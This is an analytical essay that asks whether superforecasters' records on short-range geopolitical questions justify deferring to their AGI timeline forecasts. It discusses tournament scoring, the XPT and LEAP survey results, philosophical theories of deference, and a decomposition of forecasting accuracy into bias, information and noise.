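# Whether superforecasters' geopolitical track records justify deferring to them on when AGI will arrive

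## Who superforecasters are and what dates they have given for AGI

Superforecasters are people whom the organisers of forecasting tournaments identified as unusually accurate at estimating the probabilities of political and economic events. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, though researchers disagree about the exact test. Since 2022 several groups have asked superforecasters when AGI will arrive, and most of the answers fall around mid-century or later. Some funders, advisers and writers cite those answers when they decide how soon to expect AGI.

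It is hard to settle whether superforecasters' geopolitical track records justify deferring to them on when AGI will arrive. They became known for forecasting questions that mostly resolved (got a definite answer under a rule fixed in advance) within a year or so, but many of their own forecasts put AGI decades away. Some of the confusion is about who counts as a superforecaster and what event each date refers to.

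### The tournament behind the name

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting competition from 2011 to 2015 under a programme called ACE. It wanted to find the best way to combine many people's judgments into one probability, and it recruited several research groups to compete. According to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021), each group built its own platform and ran its own tournament, but all used the same questions so IARPA could compare them fairly.

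The questions covered several domains, with horizons from a few weeks to several months. A typical question was whether a specific event would happen by a deadline, such as a leader leaving office or a currency falling below a certain rate by the end of June. Participants gave a probability and could change it as the news changed. After the deadline, it was usually clear whether the event had happened.

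One of the competing groups was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. It signed up thousands of volunteers, and each year it named roughly the most accurate 2% superforecasters and put them in teams together for the following year. The label therefore covers both the talent that showed in their scores and the good working conditions they were given afterwards. Some people also reach the top 2% in a single year by luck, so superforecasters' later results are better evidence of skill than the ones that got them selected.

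People interested in AI noticed the project fairly early. In *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo (2019) treated its data as important evidence about how to make accurate predictions in general. Any appeal to superforecasters on AGI depends on that generalisation.

Some people who never went through this selection are now also called superforecasters. Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the project, objects to this looser use. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* says that the "Pros" on Metaculus, a popular forecasting website, are good forecasters but not superforecasters, because superforecasting means a specific team-based process. The company sells forecasts under that name, so it has an interest in keeping it exclusive. The narrow meaning is still the right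 one here, because the track record at issue belongs to the people who were in the tournaments.

Using the term "superforecaster" loosely can change the answer by decades. Writers sometimes cite Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong reputation, alongside the superforecasters, though it has given much earlier dates for AGI and says only a few of its members are superforecasters. In January 2023 it gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030 and 63% by 2050. Its definition of AGI was based on a demanding form of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by talking to both. No panel made up of superforecasters gave probabilities close to these at the time.

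### How a forecast earns a score

The usual measure in these tournaments is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. Someone who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25.

Suppose Anna gives 70% to each of ten events and seven of them happen. She scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 on each of the seven and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 on each of the other three, for an average of 0.21. Her calibration, the match between her probabilities and actual frequencies, is perfect because the events she called 70% likely happened 70% of the time. Yet she does only slightly better than someone who says 50% to everything and scores 0.25, because she could not tell the seven events from the three. Ben gives 90% to the seven that happen and 10% to the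 three that don't, so he scores 0.01 on every question. His calibration is slightly off, since everything he called 90% likely happened, but he is a much better forecaster than Anna.

(Papers on the Good Judgment Project often use an older version of the score that also counts the error on the "no" side. It doubles every figure for a yes-or-no question, so there the person who always says 50% gets 0.5.)

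Neither measure can be applied until questions resolve, and calibration requires many resolved questions. A forecast of a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 can't be scored until AGI arrives or the deadline passes, and even then it is only one data point. Superforecasters' reputation for accuracy therefore comes from other questions.

### Two panels that put the question to superforecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022, was the largest early attempt to get superforecasters to think about AI. Its organisers became the Forecasting Research Institute, whose *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the tournament as a contest between superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological risk.

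Participants worked through 59 questions. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), everyone first forecast alone, then joined a group made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers next merged each superforecaster group with an expert group so the two sides could argue, and participants submitted forecasts again. Because the organisers couldn't pay for accuracy on questions about 2100, they rewarded participants on those questions for predicting what other forecasters would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. They also gave prizes for good written reasons. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

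The published head counts conflict. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, written with the institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Williams's post on the tournament's biological questions, also written with the institute, gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Williams's figures must be right, because the same post records that 89 superforecasters completed the survey at the start of the tournament. The XPT used "superforecaster" in its narrow sense. According to Williams, it covered people who held the label in a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, and top performers in later short-run tournaments that Good Judgment Inc. organised.

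Only about a third of the 89 superforecasters answered the questions on AGI, as did between five and nine AI specialists.

The institute's second panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in June 2025 and is still running. It surveys the same people about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) presents it as a way to track in numbers what AI experts, superforecasters and the general public expect. At launch, LEAP had more than 300 experts (computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Its advantage over the XPT, in which participants debated a single set of forecasts for months, is that the institute can ask the same people a question again later and see who has changed their forecast.

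### The dates

Except for the 2081 date, the XPT figures below come from Hadshar. The LEAP figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). All are medians across the superforecasters who answered.

| Panel and date | Superforecasters answering | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment, 2022 to May 2023 | 21 in the first round, more later; final total not reported | "Artificial General Intelligence" exists by 1 January of the year | 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070, 60% by 2100 |
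| XPT, closed 31 October 2022 | 27 to 32 | The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 1% by 2030, 21% by 2050, 50% by 2081 (from a fitted curve), 75% by 2100 |
| XPT, closed 31 October 2022 | 32 to 34 | One publicly known system meets four criteria for "advanced AI" | 2060, with a 90% range of 2035 to 2120 |
| XPT follow-up survey, November 2022 to February 2023 | 78 | Cheap AI can fully substitute for human labour, or changes the world as profoundly | 13% by 2070 |
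| LEAP wave 8, 20 April to 11 May 2026 | Not reported for this question; 60 on the panel at launch | Most LEAP panelists agree that a commercial AI system outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median year 2047 |

The Good Judgment row comes from a project in which superforecasters reviewed a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on the danger from AI systems that seek power. Twenty-one of them first worked alone, then moved to a shared platform where they could challenge one another and other superforecasters joined in. The last round of updates was in May 2023. Carlsmith cites the 40% for 2070 in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The forecasts on the two main XPT questions predate ChatGPT, which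 OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. This row had its final update six months after that release, though people sometimes describe all the early superforecaster dates as older than ChatGPT.

The 2081 date also needs a caveat, because no XPT forecaster was asked for a median date on the Bostrom question. They gave probabilities for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and a curve fitted to those answers crosses 50% in 2081. A straight line between the 2050 and 2100 answers would cross at about 2077. The 2081 date is a fair summary of what they thought, but it isn't precise to the year.

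"Advanced AI" was defined more concretely, as a single system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions well across many fields, do well on interview-level programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. The superforecasters expected such a system about two decades before Bostrom would say that AGI had arrived, so they evidently considered it a less demanding standard.

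The rows use different definitions and panels, so the table doesn't show a trend. Comparing forecasts for 2070 shows most clearly how much the definition matters. In the follow-up survey, the XPT superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance by that year. A straight line through their answers about Bostrom gives roughly 42% for the same year, and they had given "advanced AI" a 50% chance by 2060. Differences in who responded explain almost none of this, because Hadshar found that the people who completed the follow-up had made practically the same Bostrom forecasts as the whole group. Some of the gap may come from differences in effort, since the follow-up had neither incentives nor discussion.

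Superforecasters' answers within the follow-up survey were also inconsistent. About 26% gave AGI at least even odds by 2070, while about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that it would arise within 50 years (by the end of 2072), a gap that the two extra years cannot explain.

Good Judgment's panel had a similar spread. Its superforecasters gave median forecasts of 40% for AGI by 2070 but 80% for it becoming possible and affordable by then to build what Carlsmith calls APS systems, meaning AI with advanced capabilities that makes plans and understands its strategic position. The reviewers also disagreed widely with one another. When the first 21 answered the APS question alone, their probabilities ranged from 5% to 91.5%. A writer citing "the superforecasters' view" of AI by 2070 can therefore choose among medians ranging from 13% to 80%.

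### What the 2047 in the LEAP survey means

The LEAP date is the easiest to misquote, because it is conditional. The institute put two questions to its panel: how likely is it that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists, and, if that does happen, in what year? The median superforecaster said 80% to the first and 2047 to the second. The probability of AGI by 2047 is then the chance that it comes before 2100 at all, multiplied by the chance that it comes by 2047 given that it does:

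0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

That is about 40%, so superforecasters do not think AGI is more likely than not by 2047. The other 20% covers cases where AGI comes after 2100 or never, and cases where some people think it exists but the panel does not agree.

The overall probability reaches 50% in the year when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.80 × 0.625 = 0.50. The experts also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2050 and a 75% point of 2065, so their 62.5% point falls roughly halfway between those years, at about 2057. The Forecasting Research Institute published only the median year for superforecasters in its announcement, but if their uncertainty has a similar shape, their unconditional median falls in the mid-2050s.

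These figures are also approximate because multiplying two medians does not necessarily give the median of the individual products. For example, suppose three forecasters give AGI a 60%, 80% and 95% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 50%, 40% and 90% chance, respectively, of arriving by 2047. The medians are 80% and 50%, and their product is 40%. But the forecasters' overall probabilities of AGI by 2047 are 30%, 32% and about 86%, with a median of 32%. Calculating the exact median for the survey would require each panelist's pair of answers. It is reasonable to read the survey as giving about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047, but not as predicting that AGI will arrive in that year.

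The definition is also slightly inconsistent. The announcement's main text uses the 90th-percentile standard in the table, but a footnote refers to outperforming "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The footnote's standard for quality is higher and includes no cost limit.

Even so, the newest row bears directly on deference because superforecasters are no longer more cautious than experts, as they were in the XPT. In 2022, the superforecasters' median for advanced AI was 2060, against 2046 for the experts, and they gave about a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050, against the experts' 45.5%. In spring 2026, the superforecasters said 2047 and the experts 2050. That three-year gap is too small to call superforecasters the bolder group, given that the middle half of the experts' own distribution runs from 2039 to 2065. In the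 same wave, the median superforecaster expected an AI model to reach 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more in 2028, and the median expert expected this in 2030.

Part of this is a real change of mind, though the AGI rows alone could not show that. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP's panelists rated how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for comparing technologies. Among those who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months, about twice as much as the experts' average, which rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The claim that superforecasters expect AGI later than experts do is based on forecasts from 2022.

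## What deference is and what the argument for it assumes

Deferring to superforecasters on AGI means moving one's probability towards theirs because of who they are, without checking their reasons. Someone who is convinced by a superforecaster's reasons isn't deferring, since the same reasons would be just as convincing from a stranger. Most disputes about deference are about how far to move.

### From no weight to full weight

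Suppose Clara thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2035 and then learns that superforecasters put it at 10% (both numbers are invented). She could adopt their 10% outright. She could treat their forecast as no evidence and stay at 50%. Or she could give it some weight and end up in between, and a common way of doing that is to average the log-odds:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = (1 − w) × ln(c / (1 − c)) + w × ln(s / (1 − s))

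Here c is Clara's probability, s is the superforecasters', w is the weight she gives them (from 0 to 1), and p is her final probability. Her odds are 1 to 1, with a logarithm of 0, and theirs are 1 to 9, with a logarithm of about −2.20. At a weight of 0.5, the average is −1.10, which means odds of 1 to 3, or 25%. At 0.2 she ends up at 39%, and at 0.8 at 15%, so two people who both say they take superforecasters seriously can differ by 24 percentage points.

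Averaging the plain probabilities would have given her 42%, 30% and 18%, which isn't very different. The method matters much more for small probabilities. In *The Extinction Tournament*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked whether the XPT should lower his 33% estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction. The superforecasters had put extinction from all causes by 2100 at about 1%, so their figure for AI could be no higher. If the two estimates cover the same period, equal weighting gives him 17% by plain averaging but under 7% by averaging log-odds.

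Neither kind of average is always the rational way to combine two estimates. An average can't fall outside the range of the estimates, but sometimes the right answer does. If two people both start at 50% and independent pieces of evidence bring each of them to 80%, someone who trusts both should go to about 94%, because each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by four. The weight w is a rough measure of how much one trusts somebody, and it's useful mainly because choosing it makes people put a number on that trust.

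The philosopher Adam Elga gives a more exact account of complete deference in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006). He imagines a weather forecaster whom he trusts completely, so that if her probability of rain is 60%, his is too. But if he has secretly been seeding the clouds, he should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding. Similarly, even a reader who trusted the XPT superforecasters completely should ask what they would forecast about AGI after seeing the AI systems released since October 2022, rather than simply adopt the probabilities they gave then.

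Elga thinks complete deference is almost never reasonable. If a weather forecaster announced that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, he would conclude that something had gone wrong with her. The standard definitions of deference also fail for experts who doubt their own reliability. *Deference done better* offers a definition meant to cover such experts, in which deferring to someone means preferring to make any decision with their opinions rather than one's own. By this definition, a funder who cites superforecasters' dates isn't deferring to them if the funder wouldn't use those dates to decide whether to pay for a project that is useful only if AGI comes after 2040.

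### How an outsider can rate an expert

Elga doesn't try to say how much trust a particular advisor deserves, which he considers a huge question with different answers in different fields. Alvin Goldman, also a philosopher, takes up part of that question in *Experts* (2001). He imagines a novice who has to choose between two experts with contradictory views and can't become an expert first. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree with each, how people who assess experts rate them (including through formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

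A novice can't check many of the claims in an expert's argument, so comparing experts' arguments is of limited help. The novice may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other never manages to. Goldman counts this as some evidence of greater expertise, but warns that a practised debater can seem well informed without being so.

Counting heads has a different problem. If a second expert would have agreed with the first whether or not the first was right, the second one's agreement adds nothing. In Goldman's notation, where X(H) means that expert X believes claim H and Y(H) means that expert Y does, Y's agreement is extra evidence only if

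P(Y(H) | X(H) and H is true) > P(Y(H) | X(H) and H is false)

A guru's obedient followers fail this test, however many there are. Superforecasters are more independent than that, but they often work in teams and read one another's reasons, so sixty of them provide less evidence than sixty forecasters working separately would. This also applies to AI researchers who all read the same few forecasts.

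Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence about which experts to trust. His example is a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130. Only a specialist can predict it now, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether the prediction was right. A person who keeps getting such predictions right must have knowledge or methods that the novice lacks, and the novice can tell this without learning any astronomy. Forecasting tournaments are close to a deliberate version of this test.

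However, Goldman means a track record on earlier questions *in the same domain*. Superforecasters have a long record if the domain is forecasting, but a much shorter one if it is progress in AI. A novice can't easily tell which is the right domain for an AGI date, because that depends on what makes AGI forecasts accurate. *Evaluating expertise* distinguishes judging an expert only by past accuracy (a "black box" assessment) from examining what makes the expert accurate (a "clear box" assessment), which gives a better idea of how far the skill extends. The geopolitical record is black-box evidence, so applying it to AGI requires a clear-box claim about why superforecasters did well.

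Some critics in AI safety, who would give superforecasters' views on AI almost no weight, have a stricter list than Goldman's. They recognise four main grounds for deferring to someone:

- a visibly good track record in exactly the domain in question;
- strong selection for being right about that domain, as in mathematics, where colleagues can check a proof;
- a habit of making arguments about it that turn out to be correct when one is able to check them;
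- being much more intelligent than oneself, and probably honest.

The critics think superforecasters fail on all four grounds. The first ground is Goldman's track record, the second resembles his credentials, and the third is his argument-based evidence, as it applies to a listener who can follow some of the argument. The fourth has no real equivalent in Goldman, and the critics leave out his evidence from the agreement of other experts.

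On the second and fourth grounds, the critics argue that becoming a superforecaster is a much weaker filter than becoming a mathematician, and no better a reason for deference than a perfect score on the SAT, the American college admissions test. The SAT comparison is unfair because tournaments select people for forecasting accuracy, which anyone can verify once the questions resolve and which is much closer to what Clara wants than a high test score is. The critics can fairly object that tournaments selected for accuracy on other kinds of forecast, but they already made that objection under the first ground.

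Taken literally, that first ground also rules out too much. Nobody has a scored record of predicting when AGI will arrive, because it hasn't arrived. The closest questions that have resolved are about things like benchmark scores, and an AGI date also depends on investment, regulation and how the technology spreads. Critics who trust AI specialists on AGI are therefore also relying on records in neighbouring domains, though they may be right that the specialists' domains are closer to AGI.

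### The argument in full

People who cite superforecasters' AGI dates seldom spell out why the record supports them. The full argument needs something like these steps:

1. Superforecasters have a good record on political and economic questions.
2. Their record is better than that of the other people an outsider could consult.
3. Their accuracy lasts when the horizon stretches from months to decades.
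4. Their accuracy carries over from politics and economics to AI.
5. The date of AGI is a question on which forecasting skill can make a difference.
6. So outsiders should give superforecasters' AGI dates heavy weight.

Someone who is 80% sure of each of the five premises, and treats them as independent, should be only about 33% sure that they all hold (0.8^5). That is too pessimistic, because the last three premises all concern how far the same skill extends and are probably correlated to some degree. The premises can also be partly true. If about half of superforecasters' advantage carried over to AI, Clara should give their forecasts less weight, but she would have no reason to ignore them.

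If the third or fifth premise fails, because nobody can forecast technology decades ahead or because skill makes no difference to AGI dates, that counts against Clara's forecast as well as the superforecasters'. She should then widen her range of dates and be less confident in any of them. A flaw in the argument for deferring to 10% is not evidence for 50%, though people who reject deference sometimes return to their own early date as if it were.

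The second and fourth premises are different because they are partly about how superforecasters compare with other people. If specialists turned out to be better at forecasting AI, Clara would have a reason to shift weight from the superforecasters' forecasts to theirs.

### The best case for deferring

The argument is most persuasive to someone who knows little about AI and can't spend a year learning about it. Nobody could have been an expert in every subject the tournament questions covered, so the people who did well must have relied on habits that work across subjects, such as starting from a base rate, breaking a question into parts, and revising a probability when the news changes. Forecasting AGI's arrival takes the same breadth, because the date depends on money, politics and adoption as well as research, and an expert in one of these may be naive about the others.

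Superforecasters also mostly have less at stake. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI company that is raising money has a similar interest in investors believing that AGI is near. Good Judgment Inc. has a commercial interest too, but it sells a reputation for accuracy, which does not obviously favour one AGI date over another.

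The third advantage is that superforecasters have had their forecasts scored hundreds of times. A forecaster who gives a probability for an event with a fixed deadline can't later claim to have meant something else. Nobody can yet score their AGI forecasts, so for AGI this advantage depends on superforecasters keeping up their good habits without that check.

Clara also has to act, and if she ignores superforecasters she will only be trusting someone else. *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that no choice of whom to defer to is neutral. Deferring to superforecasters favours calibration and track record, deferring to the heads of AI companies favours inside information, and deferring to the typical LessWrong user favours that community's way of reasoning. For a layperson who must pick one of these criteria, a record of being right about other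 things is a reasonable choice. A credential in AI research shows that someone can build or study AI systems, but not that they can predict when future ones will arrive.

Clara can defer to both superforecasters and AI specialists. Warren Hatch, of Good Judgment Inc., objects to framing the question as superforecasters against experts, and thinks the best results come from using both as much as possible. If AI specialists whom Clara trusts say 60%, and she gives 0.3 of the weight to them, 0.3 to the superforecasters and 0.4 to herself, the formula gives about 37%. This makes the second premise less demanding, because superforecasters can deserve some weight without being the best forecasters available, though they would still need to add something the specialists lack.

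### Whether it is circular to reject them for bad arguments

Suppose Clara now reads several superforecasters' reasons for expecting AGI late, finds them weak, and decides to give their forecasts no weight. A defender of superforecasters can object that this is circular, because Clara is judging the reasons by views about AI that she already holds and the superforecasters reject.

Elga shows what is wrong with the crudest version of Clara's argument, which counts the superforecasters' 10% as a mistake and then uses that mistake to show that they are bad at forecasting AI. In his example, two friends who consider each other equally good judges watch a long series of horse races. If one of them is 70% confident that she is right whenever they disagree about who won, then after a hundred disagreements she will think she got about seventy of them right. She will conclude that she is the better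 judge, without having learned the result of a single race. Elga considers this absurd, and the crudest version of Clara's argument relies on the same reasoning.

The critics with the four grounds have a reply. One proper reason to defer to people is that they keep making correct arguments, and the only way to tell whether an argument is correct is to use one's own judgment. The critics have done so and found superforecasters' arguments about AI poor, so they lack that particular reason to defer. They admit that they are relying on their own views here, but they deny that it's a fallacy, because they assess the other three grounds separately. Their main disagreement is about the reference class. Superforecasters tend to start from how rarely new technologies have caused extinction, while the critics think AI is more like the arrival of a new and more intelligent species. (That dispute is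 about the danger of AI, and someone could side with the critics on it and still expect AGI late.)

The reply is partly right, because nobody has to give superforecasters credit for arguments that seem bad. But Clara can assess their track record without judging their arguments, so finding the arguments bad doesn't cancel the credit they have earned from that record. To cancel it, she needs evidence that doesn't depend on the disputed question. The best candidate is their record on AI questions that have since resolved.

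Elga's discussion of deeper disagreements shows why this evidence is so valuable. He imagines Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and many other related issues. Ann doesn't regard Beth as an equally good judge of abortion, because she thinks Beth is wrong about most of those issues. If Ann sets them all aside, she has no clear basis for rating Beth's judgment. Disputes about AGI can be similar, since the two sides often disagree about many related questions. But unlike Ann and Beth's questions, some forecasts about AI resolve every year, and both sides can check them.

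Clara may still feel that some forecasts are too absurd to deserve any weight. Elga grants that this can be reasonable. If two friends split a modest restaurant bill and one calculates a share of $28 while the other calculates $280, the first can be confident that the second has made a mistake. But if the second finds $28 just as ridiculous, and each has sometimes been right in past disagreements of this kind, they should again treat each other as equally likely to be right. So an AI researcher who finds 2080 absurd should also consider whether superforecasters find 2030 absurd. *Preemptive Authority*, which defends deferring outright to experts, allows laypeople to reject some outrageous expert judgments, but not for outrageousness alone, because some outrageous judgments are true.

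Clara and the superforecasters might also disagree about how much weight superforecasters deserve. If she had to give ground on that too, she would be relying on their judgment to decide how far to rely on their judgment. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, argues that a rule of always giving ground leads to incoherent advice when the dispute is about disagreement itself, and he exempts such disputes from the rule. On his view, Clara can move a long way towards the superforecasters on AGI and still decide for herself how much weight they deserve.

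### What deference costs a group

A separate objection to deference would apply even if superforecasters were excellent. When many people adopt the same forecast, their community has fewer independent judgments and may stop noticing mistakes.

Suppose 101 people face a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of getting it right, independently of the others. A majority vote will be right about 98% of the time. Now suppose 60 of them copy one other member, Dana. Those 61 votes always decide the result, so the majority is right only when Dana is, which is 60% of the time. Each copier is still as accurate as before, but the group is now no more accurate than any one member.

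In practice, people would usually copy someone better than themselves and so benefit personally, which is why the problem is hard to avoid. Critics of deference also say that people who copy a conclusion produce fewer new ideas and often hold the belief in a vaguer form than the person who worked it out. Some of these critics would like people to say what they think after examining the evidence themselves, even if that makes the average statement less accurate, because listeners would learn more.

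This is a reason to be careful about what people report, but it doesn't show that they should ignore superforecasters when they act. Clara can tell her colleagues that she gets 50% from her own reasoning and 25% after taking superforecasters into account, and then plan around the 25%. *Tools for deferring gracefully* similarly recommends that people say when they may be deferring and keep reviewing whether the person they defer to still deserves it. It also accepts that investigating everything independently takes too much work, which is plainly true for a funder with a dozen other subjects to follow.

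Reporting both numbers would also help with double counting, which may already affect AGI forecasts. Since 2022 superforecasters' dates have come close to the experts'. This agreement is good evidence for both groups' forecasts if superforecasters reached their new dates by studying the evidence themselves. But if they moved partly in deference to the experts, a reader who gives weight to both groups is counting some of the experts' opinions twice, and readers can't tell from the published medians how much of this has happened.

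## How good the geopolitical record is, and whether it beats experts

The first two premises of the argument for deference are that superforecasters have a good record in geopolitics and that it beats the alternatives. The evidence for the first is very good, but whether the second is true depends on who the alternatives are. The most famous claim for the second is that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%, but the study people usually cite for this never tested superforecasters on their own.

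### The margin over rival teams

In the second year of the IARPA tournament, the Good Judgment Project put its best forecasters into five elite teams of twelve. According to Good Judgment's *The First Championship Season*, the median of their forecasts alone beat each rival team by 35% to 72%. These percentages are reductions in Brier score, so a 35% advantage over a rival that scored 0.20 means that the superforecasters scored 0.13, not that they were right 35% more often.

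Good Judgment Inc. has a commercial interest in these figures, but IARPA, which had none, ended the competition at that point and kept only the Good Judgment Project for the last two years. The rival teams also combined many people's judgments, so the superforecasters beat other crowds, not just individuals. They won through a combination of selection, training and teamwork, and the margin doesn't show how much each part contributed.

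Some of the other published figures are less impressive than they look. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) reports that the project's best algorithms were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. But many questions asked whether something would change, and usually it didn't. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) analysed a set of 140 questions in which change happened only about 20% of the time, so someone who always bet on the status quo would have been right about 80% of the time.

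The Brier scores for those 140 questions are better evidence of skill. Answering 20% every time would have scored about 0.16. Thirty days before the questions resolved, untrained individuals scored 0.19, which is worse than that, and ordinary teams with training scored 0.14. Superforecasters scored 0.08. (The comparison is a little unfair to the untrained forecasters, since nobody knew in advance that the right constant was 20%.)

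### Whether the skill lasts, and who has it

According to Kokotajlo, roughly 70% of the forecasters in the top 2% one year were in the top 2% again the next year. If they had got there purely by luck, only about 2% of them would have repeated. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) found that superforecasters did not slip back towards the average two years in a row, across hundreds of questions, although a group selected partly by luck should.

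Better working conditions explain some of that. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* points out that members of the elite teams were more likely than other participants to share news and ask their teammates questions. Across all the forecasters, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was 0.65. This is a cleaner test, because very few of them ever joined an elite team. At that correlation, someone who is two standard deviations better than average one year should be about 1.3 standard deviations better the next, so high scores come partly from luck but mostly from something that lasts.

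Kokotajlo also summarises what the best forecasters had in common. They were more intelligent than the other volunteers, knew more about politics, thought more open-mindedly, spent longer on each question and updated their forecasts more. About an hour of training in probability helped, and so did working in a team. A statistical model built from such factors had a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy and predicted a forecaster's score about as well as the previous year's score did. The evidence on open-mindedness is mixed, though. *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, fp21's review of research on forecasting methods, cites another study in which forecasters' own ratings of their open-mindedness were unrelated to their accuracy.

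Political knowledge is the item on that list that complicates applying the record to AI. Though superforecasters were generalists compared with a specialist in Syrian politics, they knew more than other volunteers about the subject they were forecasting.

The method for selecting superforecasters also relies on questions that resolve soon. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) recommend that organisers with enough resources recruit thousands of forecasters, ask them at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and pick the top 2%. This method can't identify people who are good at thirty-year forecasts.

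### Why less random error matters

Satopää and colleagues divided superforecasters' advantage into three parts, and the largest wasn't better information. In their model, all the evidence relevant to a question, including evidence that hasn't appeared yet, adds up to a hidden total Z\*, and the event happens if Z\* is above zero. A forecaster finds and interprets some of the evidence, which gives her own total, Z₀. Then:

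Bias = E[Z₀] − E[Z\*]

Information = Cov(Z₀, Z\*)

Noise = Var(Z₀) − Cov(Z₀, Z\*)

E stands for the average, Var for the variance, and Cov for the covariance, a measure of how much two quantities move together. Bias is a consistent tendency to expect too much or too little change. Information is how closely the forecaster's view follows the truth, where 1 means omniscience. Noise is the remaining variation.

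For example, suppose a forecaster has to give the probability that two coin tosses both came up heads. If she learns the result of the first toss, she will say either 0% or 50%, and her forecasts will vary because she has information about the outcome. If she mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one, her forecasts will vary just as much, but that variation is noise because it has nothing to do with the outcome.

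The table compares superforecasters with untrained individuals on the 140 questions, again thirty days before resolution. The last column gives each part's share of the improvement in Brier score that the model accounts for.

| | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.36 | −0.09 | 32% |
| Information | 0.32 | 0.60 | 17% |
| Noise | 1.02 | 0.28 | 50% |

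Lower noise also accounts for about half of superforecasters' advantage over ordinary trained teams. Satopää and colleagues write that "discipline may matter more than creativity", whereas earlier accounts described superforecasters as people who spot clues others miss. They acknowledge that the noise term could include systematic errors the model leaves out, though the model recovered the right values when they tested it on simulated data.

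This result seems encouraging at first for forecasting on a new subject. Someone who has learned to treat 90% and 95% as very different claims, and who doesn't change a forecast on a whim, can keep both habits on a subject she knows little about.

However, averaging several people's forecasts is an easier way to reduce noise. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, a follow-up by Satopää and colleagues, found that simple averaging improves forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. If untrained forecasters had the same information but made independent errors, averaging four of them would cut their noise from 1.02 to about 0.26, slightly less than one superforecaster's. Real people's errors overlap, so reaching that level would take more than four people.

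The AGI dates that people cite, from both AI experts and superforecasters, are medians of whole panels. Taking the median of dozens of forecasts already removes much of their noise. Lower noise is the biggest part of an individual superforecaster's advantage, so that advantage should count for much less in a comparison between panels.

Superforecasters would then have to rely on better information and less bias. These helped in the tournament, since the superforecasters' median beat teams that were also combining forecasts. But information about bond yields and ceasefires is little help with AI. Even in geopolitics, the superforecasters' information advantage over trained teams was small sixty days before a question resolved, and grew as the date approached.

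Superforecasters' low bias may not carry over to AGI timing either. On questions where change happened about one time in five, most of the other groups expected too much change, while superforecasters did not. The same instincts would make them expect too little change in a field where change is more common.

### The claim about intelligence analysts

On 1 November 2013, *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius wrote that the Good Judgment Project's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data. He attributed the comparison with these analysts to a participant in the project. In April 2014, NPR reported that ordinary people often made better predictions than analysts with classified information. Campbell (2015) recalls in *What I've Learned from the Good Judgment Project* that she first heard of the project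 from the NPR story.

The study usually cited for the 30% claim can't have been Ignatius's source. Seth Goldstein, a programme manager at IARPA, and his colleagues compared the project's forecasts with those of a prediction market inside the intelligence community, where people traded contracts that paid out if an event happened and the price served as the group's probability. On 139 questions running from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014, the project's best method scored 0.15 and the analysts' market scored 0.23, so the project's score was 34.7% lower. But Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two executives at Good Judgment Inc., point out that fewer than 20% of those questions had closed when the column appeared. Ignatius may have seen the previous year's results, though they say they don't know.

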